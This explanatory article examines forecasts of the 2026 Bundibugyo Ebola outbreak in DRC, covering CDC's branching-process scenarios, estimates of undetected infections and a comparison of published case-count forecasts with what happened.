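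Offspring counts from such data would be almost useless. With only 11% of the links, their mean would be about 0.11, although R was close to 1 by autumn. The correction for links missing at random doesn't fully apply, because the share of missing links varied from place to place. Suppose that R is 1 and k is 0.5 everywhere, and that tracers find 20% of links in an area with 90% of the patients and 95% of links elsewhere. The pooled counts would have a mean of 0.28 and a k of 0.25, so transmission would look about twice as uneven as it is.

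Offspring counts are available where tracing worked, but those are the places where the virus spread least. Uganda followed up 91% of the contacts of its first 19 patients. It had only one more confirmed case before its outbreak officially ended on 27 August, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases. Kenya had nine cases, the last in October. If a single traveller brought the virus there, the mean offspring count is 8/9, or lower if several did. A forecaster who applied these counts to Ituri would predict that the outbreak there would soon end.

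### A branching process without contact data

On 5 June CDC published a forecast model that needs no information about contacts or links. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, describe a branching process, and a supplement, *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), lists its inputs. Each simulation dates its cases in the way described earlier, starting with one person who caught the virus from an animal and stopping if the outbreak reaches 5,000 deaths. The steps specific to this model are:

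1. Draw each patient's number of secondary cases from a negative binomial distribution. Its mean comes from a range with a median of 2.87, and k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.02 and 2.20.
2. Give each secondary case a date. Nobody is infectious until symptoms begin, 5.7 to 11.3 days after infection, and the average generation interval is about 15 days.
3. Decide who dies, which is about a third of patients on average. Delete any transmission that would happen after a patient has recovered, about ten days after symptoms begin. Patients who die can still infect others afterwards, for example at a funeral.

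Because of the third step, a mean of 2.87 corresponds to an R0 of only 2.5. About 19% of transmissions would occur more than ten days after the infector's symptoms began, but two-thirds of patients have recovered by then, so about 13% of all potential transmissions do not occur.

The range for k comes from a review of Ebola outbreaks in general and is too wide to be very informative. At one end, the most infectious 20% of patients cause 90% of transmission, and at the other they cause only 30%. The uncertainty matters less here because k mainly affects whether an introduction leads to sustained transmission, which had already begun in this outbreak.

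Mooring and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the outbreak's death toll by 24 May. That toll was uncertain, with 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths reported in DRC by that date, so the team ran the analysis three times, assuming 50, 100 and 200 deaths. A simulation matched if it reached the assumed number by 24 May and had its first death by 24 April. The team ran simulations until 500 matched.

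A death count shows roughly how many people had caught the virus some weeks earlier. If a third of patients die, 50 deaths imply about 150 infections. Deaths occur on average about 19 days after infection, and with an R0 of 2.5 the number of infections triples in that time, so there would have been nearly 500 infections by 24 May. The first infection probably happened around 19 February if there were 50 deaths, and around 29 January if there were 200.

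The fatality rate could be wrong. Nearly half of DRC's confirmed patients have died. If half of all infected people die, 50 deaths imply 100 earlier infections instead of 150. But people with mild symptoms often go undiagnosed, which makes the fatality rate higher among confirmed patients than among all infected people.

Fitting the model to the number of deaths gave almost no information about R0, whose median afterwards was 2.51, practically the same as before. A fast outbreak that began in March and a slow one that began in January can both reach 50 deaths by 24 May, so a single total can't distinguish between them. The R0 of 2.5 is therefore an assumption from past Ebola outbreaks, and the projections depend heavily on it.

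### The four isolation levels

The model assumes that, from 24 May, a fixed percentage of patients are isolated, on average two days after their symptoms begin, and then infect nobody. With these delays, isolated patients cause about a tenth of the infections they would otherwise have caused. The table gives the results for 50 deaths. The second column is a rough calculation from the model's typical values.

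| Patients isolated | Approximate R after 24 May | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases by 22 August |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 65% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.4 | 0% |

When 20% of patients were isolated, 85% of simulations reached 10,000 cases, compared with 6% when 70% were isolated. At an R0 of 2.5, about 68% of patients must be isolated to bring R below 1, so isolating 70% is only just enough. In the 70% scenario, none of the simulations with an R0 below the median reached 2,000 deaths, but 20% of those with a higher R0 did.

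Assuming a larger outbreak in May worsened the projections. With an assumed 200 deaths by 24 May, 42% of simulations reached 10,000 cases even when 70% of patients were isolated. Mooring and colleagues note that assuming more deaths is much like assuming that control measures started later.

### Setting the scenarios against the case counts

On 22 August, the last day of the projections, DRC had 5,514 confirmed cases. This count is not enough to conclude that the model was far too pessimistic or that health services had isolated far more than 20% of patients.

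The model's totals include everyone infected, while the August count of 5,514 includes only people with a positive test. In July, Ihekweazu said that the outbreak might be two to four times as large as the confirmed count. Applying that range to the August count gives 11,000 to 22,000 infections. Africa CDC's estimate that health services detect 30–40% of cases gives 14,000 to 18,000. Both ranges are above 10,000, as were most simulations with 20% isolated, but mostly below 20,000, which 65% of those simulations reached.

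Each projection also assumes that a particular share of patients was isolated, and the true share is unknown. Jason Asher, who directs CDC's forecasting centre, said "A scenario is not a forecast" in the press briefing on the day of publication (*Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). Satish Pillai, who led CDC's response, thought the true percentage was at the lower end of the four levels but would not give a number. In late August, Kabasele and colleagues still had no current data on how many patients were isolated within a day.

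Many combinations of assumptions lead to the same total on 22 August, so we can't use that total to determine which combination is right. Suppose the true total was 16,000. In a rough calculation with the model's typical values and an R0 of 2.5, about 35% of patients would have to be isolated to produce that total if there were 50 deaths by 24 May, 45% if there were 100, and 60% if there were 200. With 200 deaths and an R0 of 1.9, isolating 30% would be enough.

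The confirmed counts are minimums, however, so they can rule out some optimistic scenarios. DRC had 2,642 confirmed deaths by 22 August. Only 10% of simulations that assumed 50 deaths in May and 70% of patients isolated reached even 2,000 deaths, so that combination was very unlikely. The counts can't rule out pessimistic scenarios in the same way, because undetected deaths could explain any shortfall.

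ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), published on 17 June, criticised the R0 of 2.5 as relatively high. An earlier outbreak of the same virus in the region had an estimated R0 of 1.37 (0.85 to 2.02), and de Padua and Akhmetzhanov's estimate for Uganda in 2007 is 1.55. ECDC added that the model does not account for people's own precautions, such as avoiding the sick, and that a branching process can overestimate an outbreak's size over longer periods.

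These criticisms are fair, and the outbreak's later growth gives them some support. But an R0 of 1.37 is hard to reconcile with what happened. If 20% of patients were isolated, R would have been about 1.1, too low for an outbreak with a few hundred or even 2,000 infections in May to reach 14,000 by late August. The true R0 was probably somewhere in between.

### An earlier model that included tracing

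CDC adapted its model from one it had used for Marburg virus in Ethiopia. The Ethiopian outbreak, declared in November 2025, had 14 confirmed cases by 22 December. CDC's *Scenario assessment*, published in January 2026, used only simulations with exactly 14 reported cases on day 30. The prior for R0 had a median of 0.8, and k could range from 0.01 to 10.

The Marburg model represents how health services find patients. An infected person may go to a clinic and get a correct diagnosis, with a probability of 35%. Health workers may also find them by searching the community. Tracers may find them as a contact, but only if their infector is a confirmed case. CDC didn't know how well tracing worked, so it compared two assumptions about it.

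| | Less effective surveillance | Highly effective surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that tracers find a confirmed patient's secondary case | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that community searches find an infected person | 30% | 70% |
| Infections behind the 14 confirmed cases (90% range) | 17–50 | 14–22 |

CDC judged an outbreak of fewer than 30 cases most likely, with low confidence, and by publication it no longer expected a larger one.

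The Bundibugyo model replaces all of this with a single isolation percentage. That made it quick to run, but forecasters can't use the tracing figures to inform it. A model like the Marburg one calculates the share of new cases already on a contact list, so forecasters could have kept only the simulations in which that share was 15–20%, as reported in July. This would have favoured simulations with many undetected patients and little isolation, so the tracing figures could have improved the forecast even without reliable links between cases.

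### Estimates of the outbreak's true size

Other groups estimated how many people had already caught the virus, which also doesn't require knowing who infected whom. For example, if one in 200 infected residents crosses into Uganda while incubating the virus, five infected travellers suggest about 1,000 infections among residents.

The earliest estimates were modest. Imperial College London put the number of infections on 16 May at 1.2 to 2.4 times the reported cases. Epistorm, a group led by Northeastern University, estimated a ratio of 1.16 (interval 0.4 to 2.7) for around the same date. Two methods described in Scientific American (2026) gave 306 to 2,521 and 282 to 1,345 cases for 27 May.

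By 13 June the gap between estimated infections and confirmed cases looked larger. Epiforecasts, a consortium that includes modellers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, combined suspected and confirmed cases and deaths in DRC with cases exported to Uganda. It estimated 2,321 to 8,011 infections, when laboratories had confirmed 782. Its interval for R0 was 1.29 to 3.06, which includes both CDC's value and ECDC's lower alternative. ECDC notes that the model's assumptions largely determine these results.

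There were an estimated 3 to 10 infections per confirmed case in mid-June, 2 to 4 in July and about 3 in August. The estimates come from different methods, so the fall may not be real, but it is plausible because DRC had gone from one laboratory able to test for the virus to 14 by mid-July. If detection improved, confirmed cases grew faster than infections, and a forecaster who estimated R from confirmed cases would have overestimated it.

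### Forecasts of the confirmed count

Forecasts of confirmed cases are easier to check, because the official count settles them. The ones below were all much too low.

| Forecast | For | Forecast of confirmed cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early June | 1 September | 1,442 | About 6,300 |
| Metaculus, early June | End of the outbreak | 3,680 | 12,550 by 2 December, and still growing |
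| Logistic curve, data to 14 July | Mid-January 2027 | 2,624 | About 5,000 by mid-August |
| Gompertz curve, data to 14 July | Mid-January 2027 | 3,942 | About 5,000 by mid-August |
| Constant 47.6 cases a day from 14 July | Mid-January 2027 | 10,839 | 11,114 by 10 November |

The first two figures appear beside a different question, Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), and seem to come from only nine forecasters, so they are weak evidence of what the platform's community believed. WHO reported 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August and, in its next update, 6,757 by 7 September, so the count on 1 September was between the two. The outbreak had already passed 1,442 by 9 July. The forecast of 3,680 for the whole outbreak is close to the roughly 3,400 cases of the 2018–2020 epidemic in the same region, so the forecasters may have expected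 this outbreak to be about as large as the region's worst previous one.

On the question about deaths, 34 forecasters predicted 187 by 31 May, and the answer was 301. DRC had only 62 confirmed deaths two days later, so the 301 must have included suspected deaths. A forecaster who predicted the epidemic correctly but expected the question to count only confirmed deaths would have been far too low.

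The logistic and Gompertz forecasts, published in mid-August, fit S-shaped curves to the national case totals. Both curves assume that growth slows steadily towards a ceiling, which is estimated from the slowing seen so far. The doubling time had lengthened from about 9 days in early June to 25 days in early July, so the curves predicted that the outbreak was nearing its end. WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026) gives 5,584 confirmed cases by 23 August, 563 of them new since the previous report. The total had therefore passed the upper limits of both six-month forecasts, 2,980 and 4,668, by about the time they were published.

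The analysts had already tested the Gompertz curve by refitting it to earlier data and predicting the total for 14 July. The predictions were too low every time, by 27% with the earliest data and 6% with the latest. They concluded that the projections could understate the outbreak and described them as planning scenarios.

Continuing the July growth rate would have worked better for a while. Doubling every 25 days from 2,073 cases on 14 July gives about 6,300 by 23 August, 12% above the real count. By 2 December it gives about 100,000, eight times the real count. Both approaches use only the curve of past cases, which does not show whether R will fall further, stay the same or rise again.

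### The autumn plateau

By late October, DRC was confirming 400 to 500 cases a week, and the number had almost stopped growing. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026) gives 1,472 cases for the 21 days to 7 November and 1,388 for the previous 21 days. With a generation interval of 15 days, this implies an R of about 1.04.

A constant R would keep the count this stable only by coincidence, so people may have changed their behaviour as cases rose around them. Limited testing may also explain part of the plateau. In August, laboratories tested only 72% of the suspected cases that needed a test. If their capacity had stopped growing, confirmed cases could have levelled off while infections continued to rise.

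The national figure also combines provinces with different trends. Cases were falling in Ituri but rose by 31% in North Kivu, which implies an R of about 1.2 there. If that continued, North Kivu's cases would nearly triple in 12 weeks and soon make up most of the national total, as the faster-growing type does in a multi-type branching process. In July, North Kivu was the province where almost every new patient was already on a contact list. By late autumn it had the lowest follow-up rate in the country, and an attack there on 5 November interrupted the monitoring of more than 1,000 contacts.

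ABC News reported in late October that researchers were preparing new projections and disagreed about whether the outbreak would become the largest Ebola epidemic on record. DRC would pass West Africa's total of 28,000 cases in mid-July 2027 if it kept confirming about 480 cases a week, its average since 22 August. If health services still detect only 30–40% of cases, more than 30,000 people have already caught the virus, though the West African total was also an undercount.
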